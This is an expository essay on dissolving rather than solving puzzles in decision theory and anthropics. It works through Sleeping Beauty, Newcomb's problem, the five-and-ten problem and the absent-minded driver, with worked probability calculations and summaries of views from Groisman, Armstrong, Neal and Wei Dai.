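# Dissolving rather than solving problems in decision theory and anthropics

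## The puzzles, and what it means to dissolve a question

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it does not know everything relevant to the choice. Anthropics is the study of how to reason from the fact that one exists as a particular observer at a particular time. Both fields rely largely on thought experiments, some of which have divided philosophers and mathematicians for decades. Solving such a problem means giving the right answer and defending it, while dissolving it means showing that its question needs no direct answer because the question is ambiguous, it rests on a false presupposition, or nothing depends on the answer.

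People have claimed to dissolve three problems in particular. In Sleeping Beauty, a drug may have erased part of a woman's memory, and she must say how strongly she believes that a coin landed heads. In Newcomb's problem, a person must choose between two options after somebody has predicted the choice. In the five-and-ten problem, an agent that can reason about its own behaviour seems able to argue itself into taking $5 when it could have had $10. Some of the people who formalised these puzzles came to think that the original question was bad.

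### Sleeping Beauty

A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Sleeping Beauty Problem* (2019) explains that a credence of 1 in a coin having landed heads means certainty that it did, 0 means certainty that it landed tails, and 0.5 means complete neutrality.

*Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Elga 2000) gave the puzzle its standard form. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday and again on Tuesday. After each waking, they put her back to sleep with a drug that makes her forget it. Beauty knows the whole plan beforehand, and nothing in the room indicates which day it is. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

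Halfers answer 1/2, arguing that Sleeping Beauty always knew she would wake and so has learned nothing. Thirders answer 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of the wakings follow heads. In *The Sleeping Beauty Controversy* (2017), the mathematician Peter Winkler counts about 100 articles on the question and remarks that nearly everyone who discusses it has a strong opinion.

The trouble comes from what philosophers call self-locating uncertainty, which is not knowing which person one is or what time it is, even when one knows the facts about the world. Suppose somebody tells Beauty, just after she wakes, that the coin landed tails. She now knows how the whole experiment goes, with one waking on Monday and one on Tuesday, but not which waking this is. Her credence that it is Monday should presumably be 1/2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022)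 compares this uncertainty to having a complete map without the arrow that marks "you are here".

David Lewis gave a pure case of it in 1979. Two gods know every fact about their world. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts, and neither knows which of the two he is. John Perry gave a more ordinary example the same year. He followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket to warn the shopper with the torn sack. He believed all along that this shopper was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged his cart only when he realised that he was the shopper.

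Beauty's case mixes this uncertainty with the ordinary kind. She may be in any of three situations: heads and Monday, tails and Monday, or tails and Tuesday. The first differs from the other two in how the coin landed, while those two differ only in where she is within the same course of events. Winkler notes that many philosophers accept the standard axioms of probability but doubt that these axioms can handle statements like "I am thirsty", whose truth depends on who says them and when. "It is Monday" is another such statement.

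Two principles for spreading credence over such positions come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), as defined in *Anthropic Bias* (Bostrom 2002), a person should reason as if she were a random draw from all the observers in her reference class, the group she counts herself among. In one example, a dungeon has 100 cells, 90 of them blue on the outside and 10 red, with one prisoner in each. A prisoner who knows only this should have credence 0.9 that his cell is blue. Most people Bostrom asked agreed.

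People find it harder to agree when the number of observers is in doubt. In another of Bostrom's examples, a machine tosses a fair coin in an empty world. If it lands tails, the machine creates one man, who has a black beard. If it lands heads, the machine creates two men in separate rooms, one with a black beard and one with a white beard. The rooms are dark. What should a man in one of them believe about the coin, first in the dark and then after the lights come on and he sees his beard is black?

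With SSA alone, he starts at 1/2 for tails, the known chance. A black beard was certain on tails and had probability 1/2 on heads, so by Bayes' theorem his credence in tails rises to (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/2), which is 2/3. If he adds the self-indication assumption, SIA, he starts elsewhere, because he takes his own existence as a reason to favour hypotheses on which more observers exist. Heads makes two men and tails makes one, so in the dark he gives tails only 1/3, and seeing the black beard brings him back to 1/2. Either way, his credence departs from the coin's known chance at one stage, after the lights come on with SSA alone and before they do with SIA. Bostrom rejects SIA.

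The same arithmetic works for Beauty if each waking counts as an observer. *Anthropic decision theory* (Armstrong, 2011) presents SSA as the halfer's assumption, with Beauty's wakings in the experiment as the reference class. Under SSA, heads keeps its probability of 1/2, and the two tails wakings share the other 1/2. SIA weights each outcome by its number of wakings, which gives 1/2 × 1 for heads and 1/2 × 2 for tails. Rescaling these weights to sum to 1 gives heads a probability of 1/3.

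| | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| SSA with SIA | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

### Newcomb's problem

The second puzzle concerns action. The philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969) and credited it to the physicist William Newcomb. A being whose predictions you have every reason to trust has set out two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque. You may take the opaque box alone or take both. If the being predicted that you would take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 inside. If it predicted that you would take both, it left the opaque box empty. The being has already made its prediction. In Nozick's version, it has never, so far as you know, been wrong about you, and it has often been right about other people in this situation.

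| | Being predicted one box | Being predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* gives the rival arguments in everyday words. The argument for taking one box is that people who do so tend to walk away rich, while people who take both tend to walk away poor. The argument for taking both is that the opaque box is already full or empty, so leaving the $1,000 behind gains nothing.

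The usual way to make these arguments exact is to calculate expected utility, the average utility of an act's possible results, each weighted by its probability. If utility is just money, a ticket with a 1 in 10 chance of $50 has an expected utility of $5. The probabilities have to depend on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates why with a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so does not study. He forgets that studying makes passing more likely. But "depend" can mean two things, and in Newcomb's problem the two meanings lead to different choices.

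Evidential decision theory (EDT) evaluates an act by what it would be evidence for. Suppose the being is right 99 times in 100. Taking one box is then strong evidence that the million is there, and has an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Taking both is strong evidence that the million is not there, and has an expected utility of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000, or $11,000. EDT therefore favours taking one box, and would do so as long as the being's accuracy was above 50.05 per cent.

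In causal decision theory (CDT), an act's value depends on what it would cause. Your choice cannot change what is already in the box, so the probability *p* that it contains the million is the same whichever act you choose. Taking only that box is worth $1,000,000 × *p*, and taking both is worth $1,000 more. CDT therefore favours taking both boxes, however good the predictor is.

Newcomb's story is fanciful, but more realistic cases share its structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to medical cases in which a condition and a behaviour share a cause, so the behaviour is evidence of the condition but does not cause it. It also describes two psychological twins, each deciding in isolation whether to cooperate with the other. One twin's cooperation is good evidence that the other cooperates, but has no effect on whether he does. Such examples have not ended the dispute, and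 Horwich argues in *Decision Theory in Light of Newcomb's Problem* that intuitions about familiar decisions cannot settle it.

Some causal theorists grant that a rational person who expected to face Newcomb's problem would cultivate a disposition to take one box, but hold that actually taking one box is still irrational. This concession introduces the idea of a policy, a rule that fixes in advance what an agent does in each situation it may face. If you could bind yourself to a policy before the being makes its prediction, "take one box" would be worth $990,000 and "take both" $11,000. Even CDT would then favour "take one box", because the policy helps to cause the prediction. Much depends on whether rationality applies to single acts or to policies.

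### The five-and-ten problem

Both theories assume that an agent can ask what each of its options would lead to. The five-and-ten problem shows how this assumption can fail even in a very simple decision. An agent that wants money can take either $5 or $10, with nothing hidden from it. It should obviously take the $10, but it is hard to explain how it would reach that choice if it can also reason about itself.

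An informal version on the online forum LessWrong goes roughly as follows. Suppose I take the $5. Since I maximise money, the $5 must be worth more than the $10, so I should take the $5.

Nobody would accept this argument, but its mistake is surprisingly hard to identify. "I take the $5" and "I always take the larger sum" do together imply that $5 is the larger sum. A person who imagines taking the $5 keeps her belief about which sum is larger and gives up, for the sake of argument, her belief that she always takes the larger one, but logic alone does not determine which of the two to give up.

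In a second version, the agent searches for true statements of the form "if I do X, I get y", and then does the X with the largest y. It knows that $10 is more than $5 and infers that it will never take the $5, so "I take the $5" is false. In classical logic, "if P then Q" is true whenever P is false, so "If I take the $5, I get a million dollars" is true. No true statement about taking the $10 has as large a y, so the agent ends up taking the $5 because it inferred that it never would.

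An obvious remedy is a better "if", which works well for students but less well for an agent that is a fixed program with a fixed input. When people say what would have happened had the student not studied, they do not count every answer as true merely because he did study. On Robert Stalnaker's 1968 analysis, such a statement is true if its second half holds in the nearest possible world where its first half does. But a fixed program's output on a fixed input is a matter of logic, so there is no possible world in which it comes out differently, just as there is none in which 7 is an even number. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Stalnaker's analysis counts a conditional as true when no possible world satisfies its first half, so the promise of a million dollars counts as true again.

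A logical counterfactual, which philosophers also call a counterpossible, is a claim about what would follow if a logically impossible statement were true. LessWrong describes the five-and-ten problem as the question of how to construct a theory of such claims. Whether an algorithm takes the $5 depends on what its designer allows it to deduce about itself, and in some formal versions a valid proof leads the agent to take it.

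### Solving and dissolving

The stock example of a question that needs no direct answer is whether a tree falling in a forest makes a sound if nobody hears it. One person says yes, because the trunk sets the air vibrating. Another says no, because a sound is an experience and nobody there is having one. Solving the problem would mean declaring one of them right. But they agree that the air vibrated and that nobody had the experience, and both would expect a recorder left in the forest to pick up the crash. They disagree only about whether to call the vibration or the experience "sound".

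Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and decision theory, thinks that stopping there, as many philosophers would, is premature. In *Dissolving the Question* (2008), he accepts that the two people disagree about nothing they could observe, then asks why they were arguing at all. Neither defining the terms more carefully nor proving the question meaningless explains that. His main example is free will. Refuting it does not explain what goes on in the head of somebody who feels free. He considers a question dissolved only when one can describe, step by step, how a mind produces it.

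Yudkowsky sketches such an account for the tree, using a small network in which a central unit stands for "sound" and outer units stand for the features that normally go with it, such as vibrating air and somebody hearing. The central unit is a useful shortcut because the outer units ordinarily switch on together. In the empty forest, the unit for vibrating air is on and the unit for hearing is off. The central unit is still undetermined even though every outer unit has a known value, and Yudkowsky suggests that from the inside this feels like a fact not yet discovered. He contrasts this account with explanations that might give a motive for the confusion but don't show how it works, such as the idea that our ancestors lost status by conceding arguments and so evolved an instinct to quarrel about words.

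Yudkowsky also offers a test based on feeling: if any dissatisfaction remains, or any sense of having been talked into something, the question has not been dissolved. For example, according to *samshap's Shortform*, several LessWrong readers were unsatisfied with a well-known post that claimed to dissolve the Sleeping Beauty puzzle by making Beauty's answer depend on how the experimenters reward it.

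The demand for an explanation seems sound, since without it anyone can dismiss a hard question by calling it confused. The test by feeling is less reliable. Many people can follow the proof that 0.999... equals 1 and still feel uneasy, but their unease is no evidence against the proof. Satisfaction is unreliable too, and Yudkowsky himself warns that a crushing refutation can be very satisfying while explaining nothing. Lingering dissatisfaction is probably best treated as a reason to look again.

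### Three kinds of claim

People who say a question needs no direct answer may mean quite different things, and they take on different burdens of proof.

People who say a question should be dissolved may mean that it is ambiguous. It then has two or more readings, each with its own answer, and the dispute lasts because the parties switch between them. To support this claim, one has to set out the readings and show that the parties agree once they keep to one at a time. People have made this claim about Sleeping Beauty from early on. "The probability of heads" might mean the share of experiments in which the coin lands heads, which is 1/2, or the share of wakings that follow heads, which is 1/3. Winkler calls people who accept either answer, depending on the interpretation, "dualists", and people who think the problem cannot be well posed "objectors". Bets are a natural way to separate the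 readings, since one bet can pay once per experiment and another once per waking, but LessWrong's *Sleeping Beauty Paradox* records disagreement about which credence goes with which bet.

A question can also be clear but presuppose something false. Asking what lies north of the North Pole wrongly assumes that there is a further north, even though no word in the question is ambiguous. Dissolving such a question means identifying the assumption and showing that it fails. For Newcomb's problem, the suspect assumption is that the story describes one complete decision problem. We are told that the being predicts well, but very little about how. Critics argue that without this information there is no fact about which choice is better, and that each side has filled the gap in its own way.

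Dissolving a question can also mean claiming that its answer isn't needed for a particular purpose. A person offered a bet that pays $10 on heads and $10 on tails can accept it without any view about whether the coin is fair. The five-and-ten problem may be similar. Some theorists hold that an agent can choose well without working out what would have followed if its program had given a different output. If they are right, a decision-maker doesn't need a theory of logical counterfactuals, though one might still interest logicians. Stuart Armstrong treats Sleeping Beauty in a similar way, looking for the right decision without assigning any self-locating credence. Anyone who makes this kind of claim has to say what purpose they have in mind, and others may not accept it. A thirder, for example, may want to know what Beauty should believe rather than how she should bet.

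## The view that Sleeping Beauty asks several questions at once

On the ambiguity view, halfers and thirders can both be right, because they are answering different questions about the coin.

### Counting wakings and counting runs

Suppose researchers repeat the experiment 1,000 times. About 500 tosses land heads, and Beauty wakes once after each. The other 500 land tails, and she wakes twice after each, so she wakes about 1,500 times in all. About 1/3 of these wakings follow heads, but about 1/2 of the runs are heads runs. *Sleeping Beauty Remains Undecided* ranks the long-run share of wakings among the strongest arguments for 1/3, but the same runs also give the halfer's figure of 1/2.

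The split also appears when someone scores Beauty's answers. Suppose that at each waking she reports a probability *p* for heads and scores log *p* if the coin landed heads, or log(1 − *p*) if it landed tails. The best possible score is 0, and confident mistakes score far lower. This rule rewards honesty because a person whose credence in heads is *q* expects to score *q* log *p* + (1 − *q*) log(1 − *p*), which is largest when *p* = *q*.

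Beauty cannot tell her wakings apart, so she gives the same *p* each time. If the researchers add up her scores over all her wakings, a tails run counts twice, and her expected score for the experiment is

½ log *p* + ½ × 2 log(1 − *p*) = ½ log *p* + log(1 − *p*).

With natural logarithms, the slope of this expression is 1/(2*p*) − 1/(1 − *p*). It is zero when 1 − *p* = 2*p*, so her best report is 1/3. If the researchers instead score her once per run, her expected score is

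½ log *p* + ½ log(1 − *p*).

The slope is now 1/(2*p*) − 1/(2(1 − *p*)), which is zero when *p* = 1/2. The table gives the expected scores with logarithms to base 2.

| Beauty's report | Score summed over wakings | Score once per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | −1.377 | −1.085 |
| 1/2 | −1.500 | −1.000 |

Kierland and Monton's *Minimizing Inaccuracy for Self-Locating Beliefs* (2003) measures inaccuracy by the squared distance between Beauty's credence in heads and the truth, which is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. When inaccuracy is summed over the wakings in a run of the experiment, reporting 1/3 gives an expected total of 1/3, against 3/8 for reporting 1/2. When it is averaged over the wakings instead, 1/2 does better, with an expected inaccuracy of 1/4 against 5/18. Summing gives tails twice the weight of heads, while averaging weights them equally, so any scoring rule that rewards honesty,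 including the logarithmic one, will lead Beauty to report 1/3 under summing and 1/2 under averaging.

Kierland and Monton think each goal is reasonable. Beauty may want all her opinions to be as accurate as possible, which favours minimising their total inaccuracy. Or she may care only about the opinion she has now. Since she doesn't know which waking this is, her best estimate of its inaccuracy is the average over the wakings this might be. They conclude that neither side is mistaken and that they have different goals.

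The question may also have more than two readings. *Sleeping beauty an accuracy based approach*, a 2025 post, considers wakings from more than one run of the experiment. Suppose Beauty goes through two runs and her score is averaged over all the wakings in both. The share of wakings that are heads wakings is 1 if both tosses land heads, 1/3 if only one does, and 0 if neither does. The expected share is 1/4 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0, so her best report is 5/12. As the number of runs grows, the best report falls towards 1/3.

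### Two set-ups

The physicist Berry Groisman gave the best-known statement of the ambiguity view in *The end of Sleeping Beauty's nightmare* (2008). He argues that "the coin landed heads" does not pick out an event until one says which experimental set-up it belongs to. His example leaves Beauty out. A machine tosses a fair coin and puts one green ball in a box if it lands heads, or two red balls if it lands tails. It repeats this until the box is full, then draws a ball at random.

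On each toss, the probability that a green ball goes into the box is 1/2. But after *N* tosses the box holds about *N*/2 green balls and *N* red ones, so the probability of drawing a green ball is 1/3. Groisman thinks people confuse these two events because every green ball in the box got there through a toss of heads. If they treat putting a green ball in and drawing one out as the same event, they seem to have proved that a fair coin lands heads a third of the time.

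Beauty's wakings correspond to the balls. Her credence in heads should be 1/2 under the set-up of coin tossing and 1/3 under the set-up of waking. Groisman thinks the researchers are asking about the set-up of waking, so he agrees with the thirders that Beauty should answer 1/3. He denies only that she has changed her mind since Sunday, because her belief on Sunday was about a different event.

Groisman also describes a variant that makes 1/3 look more natural. If the coin lands tails, Beauty wakes on every day of a 365-day year, and if it lands heads, she wakes on only one. The share of wakings that follow heads is now 1/366, and he thinks few people would want to defend 1/2 in this case. However, the coin still lands heads in half of the runs.

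Quanta Magazine's *Why Sleeping Beauty Is Lost in Time* (2016) accepts Groisman's analysis but points out that it doesn't explain why each side is so sure the other is wrong. The article suggests that people unconsciously settle on one of two natural meanings of "landed heads" before they start to calculate. This partly explains how a mind comes to find the question puzzling, which is the account Yudkowsky asks for.

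*Revisiting the Sleeping Beauty problem* (Piva and Ruffolo, 2024) shows that probability theory permits both answers by constructing a probability space for each. A probability space is a list of possible outcomes together with their probabilities. In the halfer's space, the only random event is the coin toss. If the coin lands heads, Beauty wakes only on Monday, and if it lands tails, she wakes on both Monday and Tuesday. "Beauty wakes on Monday or Tuesday" therefore has probability 1, so learning it leaves the probability of heads at 1/2.

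The thirder treats the day as random too. The four combinations of coin and day each have probability 1/4, and Beauty is awake in all of them except heads and Tuesday. The probability that she is awake is therefore 3/4, and the probability of heads given that she is awake is 1/4 divided by 3/4, or 1/3. Both probability spaces satisfy the axioms, and both give the same credences for the researchers, who know what day it is. Piva and Ruffolo infer that choosing between the spaces requires a further criterion.

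Piva and Ruffolo's own criterion is the information Beauty has. They imagine a man called Grumpy, who waits by a telephone in another room. Beauty rings him whenever she wakes, and he too loses his memory of Monday. Before the phone rings, he gives each of the four combinations of coin result and day a credence of 1/4. The call rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday, so his credence in heads becomes 1/3. Piva and Ruffolo argue that he now knows exactly what Beauty knows. They then apply Robert Aumann's theorem that rational people who start from the same probabilities cannot knowingly disagree, and conclude that she should say 1/3 too.

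A halfer could reply that Grumpy and Beauty do not start from the same probabilities. Grumpy is awake on days when no call comes, so a call gives him information, whereas Beauty cannot observe a day on which nobody wakes her. The example shows how the thirder's space could be right for somebody, but whether it is right for Beauty is still disputed. Piva and Ruffolo also reject Groisman's argument, arguing that a box filled by many tosses is a different experiment from Beauty's.

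### Counting copies of oneself

Stuart Armstrong previously held a more radical view. He thought that questions about anthropic probability have no answer, and that only anthropic decision theory (ADT), which finds the right act without such probabilities, could settle these cases. By January 2019, in *Anthropic probabilities*, he had adopted the ambiguity view, concluding that anthropic probability involves several distinct questions and so does have answers.

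His example replaces wakings with copies of a person. With equal probability, a process creates either a small world with one copy of you or a large world with *n* copies. Each copy observes a long string of random bits, the world ends, and the process starts again. After many repetitions, one can ask about several frequencies.

| Question | Answer | With *n* = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the versions of me are in large worlds? | *n*/(1 + *n*) | 0.9 |
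| What share of the worlds containing a version of me are large? | 1/2 | 0.5 |
| What share of the worlds containing an exact copy of me are large? | Depends on how many bits I have seen | Between 0.5 and 0.9 |

With *n* = 9, a thousand repetitions produce about 500 small worlds with 500 people in total, and 500 large worlds with 4,500. Nine people in ten therefore live in large worlds, although only half the worlds are large. SIA gives 9/10 as the probability of being in a large world, and SSA gives 1/2.

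The question about exact copies corresponds to full non-indexical conditioning, which the statistician Radford Neal proposed as a way to do without both assumptions. In *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), Neal advises you to take into account everything you remember, however trivial, but only as the fact that somebody with those memories exists, and to ignore the fact that this person is you.

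Suppose you have seen *k* random bits. Any given copy has seen the same string with probability 2^(−*k*), so this is the probability that a small world, which has one copy, contains somebody with your exact memories. For a large world with nine copies, the probability is 1 − (1 − 2^(−*k*))^9. The share of matching worlds that are large is the second probability divided by the sum of the two.

| Bits seen | Share of matching worlds that are large |
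|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.90 |

Before anyone has seen a bit, all the copies are identical, so every world contains a match and the answer is 1/2. As the strings grow longer, matches become rare, and a large world has nearly nine times as many chances to contain one.

The same method applies to Beauty. Let *x* be the probability that a given waking has exactly the details she now notices. Such a waking occurs with probability *x* if the coin landed heads and 2*x* − *x*² if it landed tails, so her credence in heads is 1/(3 − *x*). Real wakings differ in countless small ways, so *x* is tiny and her credence is practically 1/3, which Neal considers correct. If the wakings were exactly alike, *x* would be 1 and her credence would be 1/2.

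This dependence on detail means that Beauty can sometimes foresee a change in her own credence. Suppose her wakings start out identical, and a fair coin then lands on her bedside table. Her credence that the original toss came up heads will drop from 1/2 to 0.4 whichever side the new coin shows. This violates the usual rule that a person's present credence should equal the average of the credences she expects to have later. Armstrong attributes the drop to a change in the question, because "an exact copy of me" applies to fewer people after each observation.

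Counting worlds has its own difficulty, the reference class problem, because one must first decide who counts as a "version of me". This choice can change the answer considerably. Suppose Beauty applies SSA to a class that includes her wakings in the experiment and *m* ordinary wakings outside it. On heads, one of her 1 + *m* wakings belongs to the experiment, and on tails, two of 2 + *m* do. By Bayes' theorem, her credence in heads on finding herself in the experiment is (2 + *m*)/(4 + 3*m*). This is 1/2, the halfer answer, when *m* is 0, about 0.36 when *m* is 8, and close to 1/3, the thirder answer, when *m* is large.

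Neal objects that the choice of reference class reflects no belief about the world, so it should not affect what anyone believes about a coin. He shows that the choice makes no difference if one also adopts SIA, provided the class includes everyone who might have observed what you have. Armstrong responds that changing the class changes the question, so a different answer is unsurprising. This is consistent, but it implies that there are as many questions as ways to define the class.

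Armstrong accepts this view. He had originally assumed that there was one question. Because anthropic decision theory gave one decision while theories of anthropic probability disagreed, he concluded that only the decisions were real. He now thinks that each question has an exact answer and that a decision determines which question matters. On his account, people argue about anthropic probability because none of the questions is both stable and close to what they intuitively mean by it.

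A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that there is a single well-posed question. The commenter reasoned that because copying is physically possible, tiny copying events must be happening to each of us all the time. The commenter added that the frequencies of these events must be stable, since the world looks stable, and that a clever enough person could choose between SSA and SIA by consulting their own memories.

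It isn't clear that memories could do this. Suppose a fair coin is tossed twice, and each tails doubles the number of copies while each heads leaves it unchanged. The four equally likely histories end with one, two, two and four copies. The average share of heads remembered is 1/3 across the nine copies but 1/2 across the four histories. Each person remembers only one history, and what they should have expected to remember depends on which average is relevant. Still, the comment points to a difference from the falling tree. People arguing about "sound" expect the same thing from a recorder in the forest, while a halfer and a thirder who are about to learn how the coin landed differ in how strongly they expect to hear "heads".

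### Which question is Beauty asking?

Beauty seems to have only one question when she wakes, which is how confident she should now be that the coin landed heads. Telling her that a third of wakings follow heads and that half of runs are heads doesn't answer it, because she knew both facts on Sunday. She still lacks a reason to base her confidence on one rather than the other. The mathematician Martin Barlow identifies the same gap in *Inference for Multiple and Conditional Observers* (2024). He finds it easy to calculate the long-run share of wakings that follow heads, but sees no clear way to connect this share precisely with the probability Beauty should use.

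Groisman thinks the wording makes the connection, because the researchers ask for her credence on waking. He explains this by imagining that they have written the result on a piece of paper and asking how likely it is that they wrote "heads". But a halfer would answer 1/2 to that question too. Not everyone who separates the set-ups arrives at 1/3, either. Mariolis (2014), in *Revealing the Beauty behind the Sleeping Beauty Problem*, distinguishes the toss from a second experiment, in which the coin is tossed and, if it lands tails, Monday or Tuesday is chosen at random as Beauty's present day. Heads has probability 1/2 in both. Groisman and Mariolis agree that people have conflated two experiments, but they give Beauty different answers.

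Ape in the coat, a pseudonymous LessWrong writer, made a similar complaint in early 2024. In *Why Two Valid Answers Approach is not Enough for Sleeping Beauty*, he observes that people accept that there are two readings but still believe their own is the right one. He traces this to Groisman's box. He argues that Beauty's present waking is not a draw from the wakings of many past experiments, so a closer model would involve tossing the coin once, filling the box and drawing one ball, which is green with probability 1/2. Thirders will object that tails should then lead to two draws, which restarts the original argument. He thinks the real disagreement is over whether to treat "this awakening" as a random choice among three wakings or as fixed by one of two results of the toss, and that at least one side must be wrong.

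One reader replied that nothing in the world selects a waking, since both wakings happen on tails. On this view, Beauty may choose a sampling assumption according to whether she cares about being right at each waking or once per toss. This would dissolve the problem, but only if one can show that no single reading of the question is the right one for belief, which takes more than listing the readings.

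Kierland and Monton think the choice is sometimes forced. In their variant, tails creates a duplicate of Beauty instead of a second waking. The arithmetic is the same, but they hold that her credence should be 1/2, because a person forming beliefs should not care how accurate other people's beliefs are. Builes's *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief* extends this reasoning to the original puzzle. If rationality concerns only a person's present state, then the accuracy of Beauty's beliefs at her other waking should matter no more to her than the accuracy of a stranger's, and she should average accuracy across her wakings. A thirder can reject that premise, but the disagreement is then about what rational belief is, which is hard to describe as merely verbal.

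The two readings may both be about the present moment. Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, argues that Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads to degree 1/3, but that the best way to carry her Sunday beliefs forward, given that she may lose a day's memory, leaves her credence in heads at 1/2. "How confident should I be now?" could mean either. Schwarz answers 1/2, because he denies that rational belief must always match present evidence. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, disputes his argument and defends 1/3.

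Listing the readings helps Beauty when she has a use for her credence. If she knows how the researchers will score her, she knows what to report. Armstrong similarly uses decisions to select the question. If nothing depends on Beauty's answer and she still wants to know how confident to be, she must choose among the readings herself.

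## The view that only the decision has an answer

A more radical proposal is that Beauty doesn't have to choose a reading. She needs to know what to do when she wakes, and she may be able to work that out from facts that halfers and thirders agree on, such as the fairness of the coin and the number of times she wakes after each result. Halfers and thirders could then drop the dispute between 1/2 and 1/3 without settling it.

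### Choosing a policy in advance

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the general version of this proposal. The computer engineer Wei Dai introduced it in a 2009 LessWrong post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. He pictured the agent as a program whose input is everything it remembers and perceives, and asked which output it should return. McAllister put the theory into formal notation in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* (2011).

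The agent starts with a list of ways the world might be, each with a prior probability that it never revises. It also has a list of policies it could adopt. For each policy, it works out how each world would go if it followed that policy, including whatever its copies would do and whatever anyone predicting it would have predicted. In simplified form, the expected utility of a policy *f* is

EU(*f*) = Σ P(*w*) × U(*w*, *f*),

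where the sum runs over the worlds *w*, P(*w*) is the prior probability of *w*, and U(*w*, *f*) is the utility of what happens in *w* under *f*. The agent picks the policy with the highest total. When an input arrives, it performs the act that this policy prescribes.

In Dai's first version, the agent instead chose an output separately for each input it received. Choosing whole policies works better when copies have to coordinate. Suppose two copies wake in rooms marked 1 and 2, each with a left and a right button, and they win a prize only if they press different buttons. The policy "press left in room 1 and right in room 2" guarantees the prize, whereas a copy that considers only its own room has no reason to prefer either button.

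The agent never updates, but its observations still matter because a policy can prescribe different acts for different inputs. Dai's example is an urn holding five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it is scored by the same logarithmic rule as Beauty's reports. The best policy is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, which is 1/2 at the start and 4/9 after one red ball is drawn. Someone updating by Bayes' theorem would state the same numbers.

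The two methods give different answers when what an agent would do in one situation affects how it fares in another. In the counterfactual mugging problem, a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $100. On tails, it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. If you update on that, paying just loses you $100. But an updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying has an expected value of ½ × (−$100) + ½ × $10,000, or $4,950, while the policy of refusing is worth nothing.

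The hard step is working out what would happen in each world under each policy. Dai assigned this step to a "mathematical intuition" and left how it works as an open problem. That hardly matters for Sleeping Beauty, since anyone can calculate the results of her policies.

### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein devised a problem in which planning ahead seems to conflict with thinking on the spot. In *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (1997), they describe a driver who must leave a motorway at the second of two exits to get home. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he cannot remember whether he has already passed the other. Leaving at the first exit is worth 0 to him, leaving at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1.

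He cannot plan to continue at the first junction and leave at the second, because he won't know which is which. His policy is therefore a single probability *p* of continuing at any junction he reaches. He leaves at the second exit with probability *p*(1 − *p*) and passes both with probability *p*², so his expected payoff is

4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*².

This is largest at *p* = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing would yield 1, and always leaving would yield 0.

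Suppose first that the driver cannot randomise, so his best plan is always to continue. He will pass both junctions, so when he reaches one, he gives each a credence of 1/2. Leaving now has an expected payoff of ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, while continuing gets him 1. He therefore wants to abandon his plan, although he has learned nothing unexpected. But if he would leave at any junction, he can never have passed one, so he must be at the first, where he ought to continue. Piccione and Rubinstein call this the paradox of the absentminded driver.

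Randomising does not obviously help. With *p* = 2/3, he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second two times in three, which makes 5/3 junctions per trip on average. A rule that *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) calls generalised thirding divides the probability of reaching a junction by this average, so his credence that he is at the first is 3/5. Suppose he now considers continuing with some other probability *q* from here on. His expected payoff is

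3/5 × (4*q* − 3*q*²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3*q*),

which is largest at *q* = 1/3. He planned to continue two times in three and now seems to have reason to continue only one time in three.

Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver has different things to consider when planning and when acting, but deny that there is any inconsistency. The calculation above assumes that by changing his mind now he also changes what he does at the other junction. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) presents the causal theorist's alternative, on which a deviation at one junction does not cause a deviation at the other. The driver should then treat his behaviour at the other junction as fixed at 2/3. If he is at the first, continuing is worth 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4, or 2. If he is at the second, it is worth 1. His expected payoffs are

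- for continuing, 3/5 × 2 + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5
- for leaving, 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5.

The two are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan.

This agreement depends on the driver's credence as well as on what he thinks he controls. A halfer would divide each possible trip's original probability equally among the junctions on that trip. The driver's credence that he is at the first junction would then be 2/3, so continuing would be worth 5/3 and leaving 4/3. A causal reasoner with these credences would always continue and do worse than he planned. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) concerns the general question of whether a causal theorist can justify the best advance plan by adopting suitable self-locating credences.

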